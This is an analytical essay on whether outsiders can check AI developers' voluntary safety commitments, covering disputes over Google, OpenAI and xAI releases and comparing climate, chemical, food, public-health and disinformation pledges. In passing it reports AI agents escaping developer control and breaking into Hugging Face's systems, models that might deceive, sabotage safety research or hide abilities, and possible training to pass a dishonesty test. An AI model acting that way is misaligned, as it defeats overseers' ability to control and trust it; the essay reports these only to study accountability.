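PauseAI is right to claim only that the late report violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks. If Google ran its tests before March 25, as its head of product for Gemini said, it assessed the risks in time and was late only in reporting them, and the promise to report has no deadline. A critic could answer that most readers would take that promise to mean a report at launch, because safety information is of little use to people who are already using the product. Google could have avoided the argument by promising a report within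 a month of release.

The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, because if a label could postpone a company's duties, the company could choose which releases its promises covered. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared it to a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes don't work.

PauseAI has a better case when it says Google "explicitly violated" the promise to explain the role of outsiders. The words "if at all" allow a company to involve no government, but the company still has to say so. Google did not disclose the institute's role until the model was five months old. Giving the institute the model late was not clearly a breach, since the commitment lets companies decide when outside evaluations are appropriate.

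Google could settle most of the remaining questions by publishing the dates on which it finished each safety test and gave the model to each outside tester. Those dates would not help anyone build a weapon. In its replies, Google accepted none of the three requests, and the parliamentarians had no law to compel it. Peter Kyle, then technology minister, had said before the 2024 election that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

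### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

The Midas Project's first complaint under SB 53 depends on how to read one condition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards when a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to stop a misaligned model from, for example, deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about whether every model at that level needs them.

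In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project's newsletter, points out that OpenAI says in the system card's introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards". But on page 29, OpenAI acknowledges that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment.

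Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. On OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy.

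The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't rule out autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI promotes the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks" in the introduction to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). That doesn't contradict its defence, since the introduction describes a person steering the model as it works, but a lay reader would reasonably ask what separates long-running tasks from long-range autonomy.

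Several outside readers rejected OpenAI's interpretation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who both write about AI safety, reached the same conclusion. But all three were already following the dispute, and Calvin works for an advocacy group. Their agreement would count for more if they had read the clause separately and without knowing what depended on it, as the experts did in the research on privacy policies.

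If the clause was ambiguous, as OpenAI's defence implies, no outsider could have known what the company had promised until it published its interpretation in the system card. OpenAI does not appear to have revised the clause in the framework since then, so a reader who wants to know how the company interprets it for the next model has to consult the system card for an earlier one.

Settling the case would take evidence about what the condition meant and whether the model had long-range autonomy. Drafts and messages from 2025 might show what OpenAI's staff meant by the condition when they wrote it, and a court could decide what it required. The question about autonomy is technical, and full access to OpenAI's tests might not answer it, because the company says the tests are only proxies.

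### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September complaint is easier for a non-expert to follow. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI described tiers of risk and the safeguards for each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI did not assign a risk tier in any of these models' system cards. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times this year.

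OpenAI rated the models on its other scale. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three versions of the model as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

The strength of the complaint varies between the framework's four categories:

- For cyber offense and for biological and chemical weapons, a reader can estimate the missing tier, because High is close to Tier 2 and Critical is close to Tier 3.
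- For harmful manipulation, OpenAI has not yet defined any tiers. Forlini describes tiers in every category, but OpenAI can't have broken a promise by failing to assign a tier that doesn't exist.
- For loss of control, the Preparedness Framework has no matching category. Its rating for self-improvement covers only part of the risk, so a reader can't estimate the tier.

The most serious gap is in the last category, which covers models that evade human control, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

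OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and repeated its earlier account of how the two frameworks relate. Readers can't tell from that account which tier any model is in.

OpenAI could argue that it had assigned the tiers internally, and that its promise to publish "details" of its assessments did not require it to publish them. This argument would be weaker under SB 53, which requires a public summary of the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk under the framework. A company would struggle to explain why its summary left out the tiers when its own framework is built around them.

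An investigator could settle the matter by asking OpenAI for its dated tier assessments of the three models, or OpenAI could publish the tiers itself. If the assessments exist, the dispute is about publication. If they don't, OpenAI skipped an assessment it had promised to make.

### What California's attorney general has done

California appears to have imposed no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, and its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has not publicly ruled on either of the Midas Project's complaints. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The public therefore can't tell whether the state examined and rejected the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, is still working on it or never took it up.

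The Hugging Face breach drew a faster response. California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. In its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16.

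The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The state could still make an argument based on SB 53, because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. But the first page doesn't support calling the suit the first enforcement of SB 53.

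OpenAI's public statements about safety are still central to the case. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A company's description of its safeguards can therefore create legal risk even where no AI law requires it to publish one, because older laws prohibit misleading the public.

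No court has ruled on these allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The state gives a very different account of that engagement, saying OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, investigators with legal powers had received little more than a reporter could find. But according to the complaint, OpenAI did make one important admission to the Attorney General's office, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

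Even a successful case under SB 53 might not cost a large developer much. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. A company might worry more about the kind of court order Bonta is seeking under the older laws, which would restrict how the company tests its models.

### xAI's missed deadline

In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a finished version by May 10. xAI missed the deadline. The Midas Project noticed, and Wiggers (2025) reported it on May 13 in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. According to AIChief's short summary of that article, *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*, the company gave no explanation.

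Two months later, the Future of Life Institute was still urging xAI to improve its "current draft safety framework" in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The finished framework (xAI, 2025) is dated August 20, 102 days after the deadline.

xAI's promise named a document and a date, so anyone could settle the case by looking at the company's website on May 11. They did not have to decide what "deployment" meant or interpret a test result. A non-expert would have found it harder to judge whether the August version was any good, but the promise about the date did not depend on that.

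Reporters still confused some of the dates in these disputes. Wiggers wrote that xAI had published its draft at the "AI Seoul Summit" in February, but that month's summit was in France. Gallagher describes the final version as six months past the company's "self-imposed deadline", but it came out roughly six months after the French summit and only about three months after the May 10 deadline. In the Google case, both TIME and Nolan date the Seoul summit to February 2024, but the UK government published the commitments on May 21 of that year. None of these errors changes who was late, but a company accused of missing a deadline could use them to cast doubt on the rest of a story.

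### Who noticed, and what changed

| Dispute | Who raised it | What the check required | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Journalists, then PauseAI and parliamentarians | Looking for a safety report, then reading the Seoul text closely | Published a card after 22 days and named testers after five months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project | Comparing a passage deep in a system card with a condition in the framework | Defended its interpretation |
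| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | The Midas Project | Knowing that OpenAI has two frameworks, then searching the cards for tiers | Said it complied |
| xAI's framework | The Midas Project | A calendar | Published the framework 102 days late |

Google and xAI eventually published what was missing, but criticism may not have been the reason. Google had said in April that a card would follow, and xAI had already promised a final version. The clearest effect of outside pressure was Google's disclosure about the UK institute, which it made after reporters had asked more than once.

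The reporters' wording matched the strength of the evidence fairly well. They wrote that xAI "missed" its deadline, but that OpenAI "may have violated" the law in September. Fortune corrected its first headline on GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of publication to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's denial higher in the story. Its April 2025 article on Gemini had stated as fact that Google's failure to release a report "reneges on previous commitments", which was too strong for a promise with no deadline.

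Public officials relied heavily on other people's research. PauseAI's note, which sets out the case behind the parliamentarians' letter, quotes the relevant commitments and links to archived copies of Google's first two model cards. The copies matter because Google had replaced the version that didn't mention outside testing. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states about the Hugging Face breach, citing Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware for what had happened. A legislator's office can work this way without any technical staff, but it repeats any mistakes the journalists or campaigners made.

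None of these people could decide who was right. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model goes on sale. She contrasts this with financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes a bill in the US House of Representatives, backed by OpenAI, that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. This would help with part of the problem, because an evaluator inside OpenAI could find out whether the company had assigned tiers to GPT-5.6. But the evaluator couldn't settle what the condition in the GPT-5.3-Codex case meant without the authority to interpret the framework. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also has to come with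 a duty to fix what the testers find.

### Can outsiders catch a misjudged threshold?

These four cases suggest that outsiders catch missing or late documents but rarely catch a company misjudging whether a model has reached a threshold. Other cases fit this pattern. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, which Nolan (2025) noted within days in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay as Google's.

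Two cases in Gallagher's article don't fit this pattern as well. xAI's August 2025 framework included a limit, later removed, of 50% dishonesty on the MASK test. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. Outsiders caught this because xAI had published both the limit and the score, and comparing them took no special skill. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The framework's introduction also described its thresholds as ones xAI "may utilize", which gives the company a second possible defence.

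A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. The public record doesn't show whether xAI had made the model more honest in general or had trained it to do better on that test.

In the other case, Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a public reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also run further tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The timing makes this plausible, but only Google can confirm it. Outsiders could tell from the scores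 that the update had probably met the condition for new evaluations, but they could not see what Google had tested or when.

Outsiders can catch a crossed threshold when the company publishes both a definite limit and the result. They did not prove in any of these cases that a company had rated a model's dangerous abilities too low. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex came closest, but OpenAI itself had announced the High cyber rating. The Midas Project could question OpenAI's judgement about autonomy, but it had no test results of its own to challenge it with.

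Companies may still misjudge their thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had put the company under heavy "pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Outsiders cannot test that belief or find out whether other companies resisted the same pressure.

Disputes that reach the press are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that in one year companies published ten reports late and misjudged ten thresholds, and that outsiders noticed nine of the late reports but only one of the misjudgements. Anyone who counted news stories would wrongly conclude that lateness was nine times as common as misjudgement. Reporters also don't usually write a story when someone checks a promise and finds that the company kept it, so the number of accusations doesn't show how often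 companies break their promises.

Critics also choose which companies to challenge. The director of PauseAI's British branch told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London, though it was also concerned about apparent violations elsewhere. The Midas Project raised three of the four main disputes, so the selection partly reflects what one small organisation had time to read. Checking every company against the same promise, as the Midas Project did for the Seoul commitments, avoids this selectivity. That check also found shortfalls at companies such as Mistral, which was not involved in any of these disputes.

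## How voluntary pledges in other industries were tracked

Researchers can avoid the bias in press disputes by checking what every company that made a pledge did. They have done this for voluntary programmes on climate, chemicals, food and public health. The table compares four of these programmes with a European code on disinformation, whose monitors could not get the data they needed.

| Programme | What companies promised | Data the trackers used | Who collected the data | Time until a published verdict |
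|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate climate targets for 2020 | To cut emissions by a stated percentage | Answers to a yearly questionnaire | CDP, a non-profit, from the companies | Four years after the deadline |
| Responsible Care (US chemical industry, 1989) | To follow codes on pollution and safety | A register of toxic releases | The US Environmental Protection Agency, from factories | About ten years after launch |
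| Healthy Weight Commitment (US food industry, 2010) | To sell 1 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007 | Sales records and nutrition labels | Market research and data firms | About a year after the deadline |
| Public Health Responsibility Deal (England, 2011) | About forty pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work | Plans, progress reports and interviews | The companies and the researchers | Four to seven years after launch |
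| Code of Practice on Disinformation (EU, 2018) | To remove fake accounts and label political advertising, among other things | The companies' own reports | The companies | About two years after signing |

### Climate targets that disappeared

In 2025, 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target (Tonello, 2026, *Emission Impossible*). Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025, *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*) followed 1,041 companies with targets for 2020 to find out what happened when those targets fell due. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

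| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about it | Received media coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it without meeting it but kept answering CDP's questionnaire. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) cites the airline Finnair as an example. By 2020, Finnair's financial statements no longer mentioned its target for that year, and the company had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

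Some of the 320 companies had moved on to more ambitious goals, while others seem to have dropped targets they expected to miss. For targets on total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from the companies' disclosed emissions, and 63% of these companies would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320, about 200 more companies would have missed, and the overall failure rate would be 28% instead of 8.5%. The pandemic doesn't explain many of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

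The figure for targets met relies on what companies told CDP. Jiang and colleagues checked that companies reporting success had cut their emissions more, on average, than those reporting failure. This supports the categories as a whole but doesn't confirm any one company's claim.

The three misses that reached the press were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, which had all already admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. The researchers found reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed, and only 26 acknowledged the miss, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed".

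Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on the typical company's share price, the tone of its media coverage, its environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals. But coverage and ratings had improved when companies first announced their targets. Kraft Heinz and FedEx may be exceptions, since their shares fell by 5.8% and 4.2% relative to expectations around the time of the news stories. Two cases are too few to show that the stories caused the falls, but if they did, they hurt companies that had been honest about missing their targets.

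In countries that required companies to publish environmental information, fewer companies reported meeting their targets, because more of the targets disappeared. The researchers suggest that companies under pressure may find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it publicly. Another possible explanation is that companies elsewhere claimed successes they hadn't achieved. AI developers could similarly let a commitment disappear under SB 53 by revising it and justifying the revision only in general terms.

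### Responsible Care and the toxic release register

American chemical companies created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

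The codes covered what companies should do but set no target levels for pollution. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could satisfy it by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association, which had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

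Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which members were keeping the pledge, but they could find out whether members were polluting less. Since 1987, the US government has required factories that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals to report how much they release. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used these reports to compare members of Responsible Care with the rest of the industry. Its data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

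A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so the researchers first needed a common unit. They used the government's "reportable quantity" for each chemical, the size of spill at which a company must take emergency action:

Weighted emissions = the sum, over all chemicals, of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is one pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for the mildest. A factory that released 10 pounds of the first kind and 5,000 pounds of the second would score 10 + 1 = 11. King and Lenox then estimated how much a factory of that size, in that branch of the industry and that year, would normally emit. The gap between the actual and expected figures showed whether the factory was cleaner or dirtier than its peers, and the yearly change in the gap showed whether it was improving relative to them.

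Members started out dirtier than comparable companies, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that membership had no detectable benefit.

The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A spokesperson could truthfully have cited this as progress under Responsible Care, and a reporter without figures for non-members would have had no reason to doubt that the programme had caused the fall.

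The study measured only routine releases of toxic chemicals, not worker safety or emergency planning, which the codes also covered. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully in the early years, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The register consists of companies' own reports, but the law required them whether or not a company had joined Responsible Care.

The industry made changes more than a decade after the programme's launch. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that third parties would verify. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal government report credited his research with directly helping the programme achieve its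 promise.

### The trillion-calorie pledge

In 2010, sixteen food companies, including Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Kellogg, promised to sell 1 trillion fewer calories a year in the United States by 2012 than they had in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid researchers at the University of North Carolina to find out whether the companies kept their promise.

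Slining, Ng and Popkin (2012), in *Food Companies’ Calorie-Reduction Pledges to Improve U.S. Diet*, published their method for checking the pledges before the results came out. They used checkout sales records bought from the market research firm Nielsen, rather than the companies' private data, so that other researchers could repeat the work. They then matched each barcode to the calories on the product's label. The checkout records left out Walmart and warehouse clubs, so the researchers filled the gap with a second Nielsen data set, in which more than 50,000 households scanned everything they bought. The companies' only role was to confirm which products were theirs.

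The companies easily kept the pledge. *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge* (Ng, Slining and Popkin, 2014) found that they sold 6.4 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, more than six times the reduction they had promised. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation announced the result in January 2014 in *Major Food, Beverage Companies Remove 6.4 Trillion Calories from U.S. Marketplace*. The companies also met the 2015 goal, according to the research team's own summary, the Global Food Research Program's *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation’s Marketplace Pledge*.

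Later in 2014, two of the same researchers published a less favorable result in *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge* (Ng and Popkin, 2014), which examined what households with children had bought since 2000. Purchases of packaged calories had been falling for years before the pledge. After 2007, purchases from the sixteen companies fell more slowly than the earlier trend predicted. If the trend had continued, by 2012 each person in these households would have been buying 42 fewer calories a day from those companies than they actually did. Purchases from companies that had not made the pledge fell faster than expected.

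These findings are compatible with the first result. Between 2007 and 2012, sales by the sixteen companies fell by 78 calories per person per day, compared with 11 for other national brands. But the sixteen companies' sales had already been falling, and the pledge does not seem to have sped up the decline.

#### The dispute over the baseline

Critics focused on the 2007 starting point. The companies made their pledge in 2010, so any fall in sales during 2008 and 2009 counted towards it. Dariush Mozaffarian, a nutrition researcher at Tufts University, argued that existing trends, which the companies knew about, fully explained the reduction. Food Politics' *The food industry's trillion calorie reduction challenge evaluated* (2014) quotes him calling the pledge a "sham". The target of 1.5 trillion calories was also small. Slining and colleagues calculated that it was 2.2% of what the companies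 sold in 2007, or about 14 calories a day for each American.

The finding that the companies fell behind their earlier trend also depends on which year is treated as the first after the pledge. Ng and Popkin used 2008. Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, point out that the industry launched its programme in October 2009 and formally agreed the pledge in May 2010. A later start date would have changed the trend against which Ng and Popkin judged the companies, and perhaps the size of the shortfall. Ng and Popkin adjusted for the recession and food prices, but the fall in calories sold is still more certain than the shortfall against what would have happened without the pledge.

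Even the baseline changed between papers. The researchers put the companies' 2007 sales at 67.3 trillion calories in their methods paper and 60.4 trillion in the final evaluation. The 6.9 trillion difference is larger than the whole reduction from 2007 to 2012. This need not affect the result, as long as they measured both years in the same way. But a reporter who took the 2007 figure from the methods paper and the 2012 figure from the evaluation would calculate a fall of 13.3 trillion, about twice the real one.

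### England's Responsibility Deal

The British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in 2011, hoping that agreements with business would bring progress faster and at less cost than legislation. By 2017 the deal had 776 partner organisations. Each partner chose from a list of pledges, submitted a plan and promised to report its progress every year. Industry strongly influenced the list, since 16 of the 21 members of the group overseeing the deal represented major companies or trade bodies. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the deal's alcohol section.

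A few of the pledges were precise. The first alcohol pledge, listed in *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, was that by December 2013 more than 80% of products on shelves would have labels showing their alcohol content, official drinking guidelines and a warning about pregnancy. A non-expert could check this by visiting enough shops. Many others were to give people information or encouragement, with no stated result.

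The evaluators had no measurements from before the deal, so they could not repeat the kind of study Ng and Popkin did. Instead, they asked whether companies would have acted anyway. For the exercise pledges, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Getting England to be more physically active*, read organisations' published plans and progress reports and judged how likely the deal was to have prompted each action. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, brought together the results for all four subjects and found that the deal had probably prompted 26% of the actions on food, 15% of those on exercise, 11% on alcohol and 7% on health at work.

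Blanchard and colleagues report that 37% of the actions in the food pledges were clearly under way before the deal and another 37% possibly were. These percentages are judgements based on companies' own descriptions, and some were close calls. Interviews still support the general conclusion that many of the actions were not new. One participant told the evaluators that "the pledges we took were ones we were already delivering".

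The pledge on trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, shows that a simple comparison over time can mislead. The share of British adults eating more than the recommended limit fell from 57% before the deal to 2.5% after it. But researchers gathered the later figures within a year of the launch, and 91% of the 90 organisations that signed the pledge had already removed or begun removing trans fats when the deal began.

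Blanchard and colleagues also found that evaluators of the Responsibility Deal and a similar Australian programme had trouble getting progress reports, some of which were late, missing or hard to find. A missing report doesn't show whether a company kept its pledge, and neither does a zero on the White House scorecard for AI companies.

### The disinformation code

The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation is the closest of the five to AI commitments, because technology companies reported on their own systems. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first to sign it, in 2018. They then published figures such as the number of fake accounts they had removed and the number of advertisements they had rejected.

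The European Commission asked national media regulators to help monitor the code. The regulators had the companies' totals but not the underlying data, and often no figures for their own country, so they could not verify the reports. They also could not interpret the totals. A company that removes a million fake accounts may have caught nearly all of them or only a small share, and only the company can estimate how many there were. After two years of reporting, nobody outside the companies could say how well the code worked, and in 2020 the Commission listed the shortage of data for independent evaluation and the lack of agreed performance measures among the code's weaknesses.

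### What made some pledges checkable

The calorie pledge was unusually easy to check because it gave a number (1 trillion), a baseline (2007) and a date (2012), and independent sales data existed. The climate targets usually had a number, a baseline and a date but no independent data, so researchers had to rely on what the companies reported. Responsible Care had independent data but none of the other three. The data were enough for King and Lenox to measure the program's effect on pollution, but nobody could use the register to show that a particular member had broken its promise.

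A numerical target is most useful when outsiders can measure the same quantity as the company. In New Zealand, the Heart Foundation and the main bread makers agreed in 2007 on a limit of 450 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams for cheap, popular breads. Blanchard and colleagues report that the share of tested breads meeting the limit rose from 49% that year to 90% in 2010. The Australian programme covered many more foods and nutrients, but after six years it had set only 12 of a possible 137 targets, so in most areas nobody could tell whether its members had succeeded.

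Data that somebody gathers for another purpose has several advantages over reports that companies write about their pledge:

- Companies can't easily stop the flow of data when the results look bad, as they could with the climate targets.
- The records usually include companies that made no pledge, which gives researchers a comparison group.
- They often go back to before the pledge, so researchers can see what was already happening.

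Using such data still takes money and skill. The calorie evaluation needed commercial records and a grant. King and Lenox had to write a computer program to match factories in the register with a business database, because companies often entered the wrong identification number. They also warn that the industry they studied was one of the most closely measured in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that such a study "would be almost impossible" in many other industries.

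### Keeping a promise and changing something

An outsider can check whether a company kept a pledge by comparing its conduct with the text. It is harder to tell whether the pledge changed anything, because the outsider has to estimate what the company would have done without it. The food companies kept their promise without any clear sign that it made a difference. A broken promise can also do a lot of good. For example, a company that promises to cut emissions by 30% might manage only 25%, but without the promise it might have cut them by only 10%.

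AI scorecards mostly measure the first of these. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had each published a safety framework months before the Seoul summit in May 2024, so they met that part of the Seoul pledge on the day they signed it. Their compliance is therefore little evidence of whether the summit affected them. Companies that published their first framework afterwards are better evidence, although the approaching European rules may also have influenced them. It is similarly hard to tell whether the companies' promises to test their models changed what they did, since a developer has commercial reasons to find out what its product can do.

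Some pledges that describe what a company already does are still useful, because they can keep the company from stopping later, when competition makes the practice harder to keep up. A commitment to halt at a capability threshold mainly serves this purpose, since it changes nothing until a model reaches the threshold. Researchers who measured the effect of such a commitment in its first two years would probably find none and would learn little about its value. They would need to study what happened once the commitment became harder to keep, as it did for Anthropic before the company withdrew its pause commitment.

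### How AI commitments compare

Most AI commitments lack the features that made the calorie pledge checkable. Developers have no common unit for measuring dangerous ability. King and Lenox could convert 246 chemicals to one scale because the government had already ranked them by danger, but nobody has put OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" on a common scale. Baselines are also rare, and Google DeepMind removed one when it deleted "2x" from its threshold for AI research.

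There is also no public register of incidents inside AI companies, since the public cannot obtain the incident reports that SB 53 requires. California's anonymized summaries will not replace such a register, because they will not identify the companies involved. The chemical register is useful because researchers can connect each release to a particular factory and its owner.

Even with better data, researchers could not repeat the Responsible Care study on AI developers. The study covered 1,500 chemical companies, but only about a dozen AI companies have safety frameworks, and there are hardly any leading developers without one for comparison. The harms that matter most are also very rare. King and Lenox measured routine pollution partly because accidents happen too seldom to show how well a company is run. For AI, researchers could similarly count smaller, more frequent failures, such as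 agents exceeding their instructions, but outsiders usually learn of these only when the company tells them.

The chemical industry's experience suggests that both data and outside enforcement matter. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a safety programme that American nuclear power companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which earlier research had found highly successful. The nuclear industry body inspected its members and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered one shutdown. King later concluded that effective programmes generally have impartial evaluation and some outside pressure, from either campaigners or the threat of regulation. Independent compliance reviews could provide impartial evaluation of AI developers, and SB 53 gives California's Attorney General some power to apply outside pressure.

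In other ways, AI companies are easier to watch. Anyone can use a released model, often within hours of its launch, and ask competing models the same questions. People living near a chemical plant in 1990 could not test what went on inside it, and a customer can't measure an airline's emissions. When a commitment is about how a released model behaves, such as xAI's former limit on dishonesty, outsiders with modest technical skills can measure that behaviour. Open models allow more testing, because researchers can run them on their own computers for as long as they like. Access to a model is much less useful for checking commitments about internal procedures or about what the model could do without its safeguards.

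The small number of companies makes statistical analysis harder but monitoring easier. One reporter could follow every leading developer's framework, while hardly anyone could follow 1,041 climate targets. When xAI missed its deadline for a finished framework, the press reported it within three days. Most of the missed climate targets had still received no coverage four years later, when Jiang and colleagues published their study. AI also attracts far more attention than most corporate targets, though that attention may not last.

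Outsiders can prepare for later checks by collecting baselines now. They can save a dated copy of each framework and list every promise that has a deadline, so that a commitment can't disappear unnoticed as the 320 climate targets did. They can also ask each new model the same set of harmless questions and publish the answers. This has to happen while the model is available, because companies retire old models and outsiders can't test them afterward.

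## How well the public judges whether promises were kept

Political scientists have asked the public which election pledges were kept in several countries and compared the answers with researchers' findings. These surveys test something different from the comprehension experiments because respondents aren't given a document to read. They answer from what they remember or have noticed, as most people would if asked about an AI company.

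### General distrust and specific verdicts

People are very sceptical when a survey asks about promises in general. *The fulfillment of parties election pledges* (Thomson, 2016) cites a survey of 33 countries. In 31 of them, more people disagreed than agreed that their elected representatives try to keep their promises. *Democratic representation through the eyes of parliamentarians* (Naurin) reports that 66% of respondents in Sweden in 2010 agreed that one can never trust any party to keep its promises. Yet researchers who check individual pledges typically find that single-party governments in Britain keep more than 70% of theirs.

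Part of the gap comes from what people count as a promise. *Les promesses électorales* (Duval, 2018) describes Naurin's interviews with 17 Swedes. When they criticised politicians, it was often for not adopting policies they thought the politicians should have adopted, whether or not anyone had promised them. Similarly, someone who thinks OpenAI should never build a dangerous model might see every powerful release as a broken promise, even if the company's framework allows it.

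Researchers avoid this problem by naming the promise. An Irish survey asked whether the governing parties had fully met, partially met or not met pledges such as hiring 2,000 more police officers. Thomson (2011), in *Citizens’ evaluations of the fulfillment of election pledges*, found that the government's conduct influenced the answers most. But party loyalty, trust, information and personal experience often made people judge more harshly than the record justified.

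### Correct verdicts in Britain and Canada

*Trust and citizens evaluations of promise keeping* (Thomson and Brandenburg, 2018) reports how 4,825 people judged some or all of six pledges that the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had made before forming a coalition in 2010. When the survey called the pledges "promises", 80% correctly said that the Liberal Democrats had not scrapped university tuition fees, and 61% that the Conservatives had not cut net migration below 100,000 a year. Smaller majorities, between 54% and 60%, recognised that the government had at least partly kept its promises on identity cards, retirement ages and income tax.

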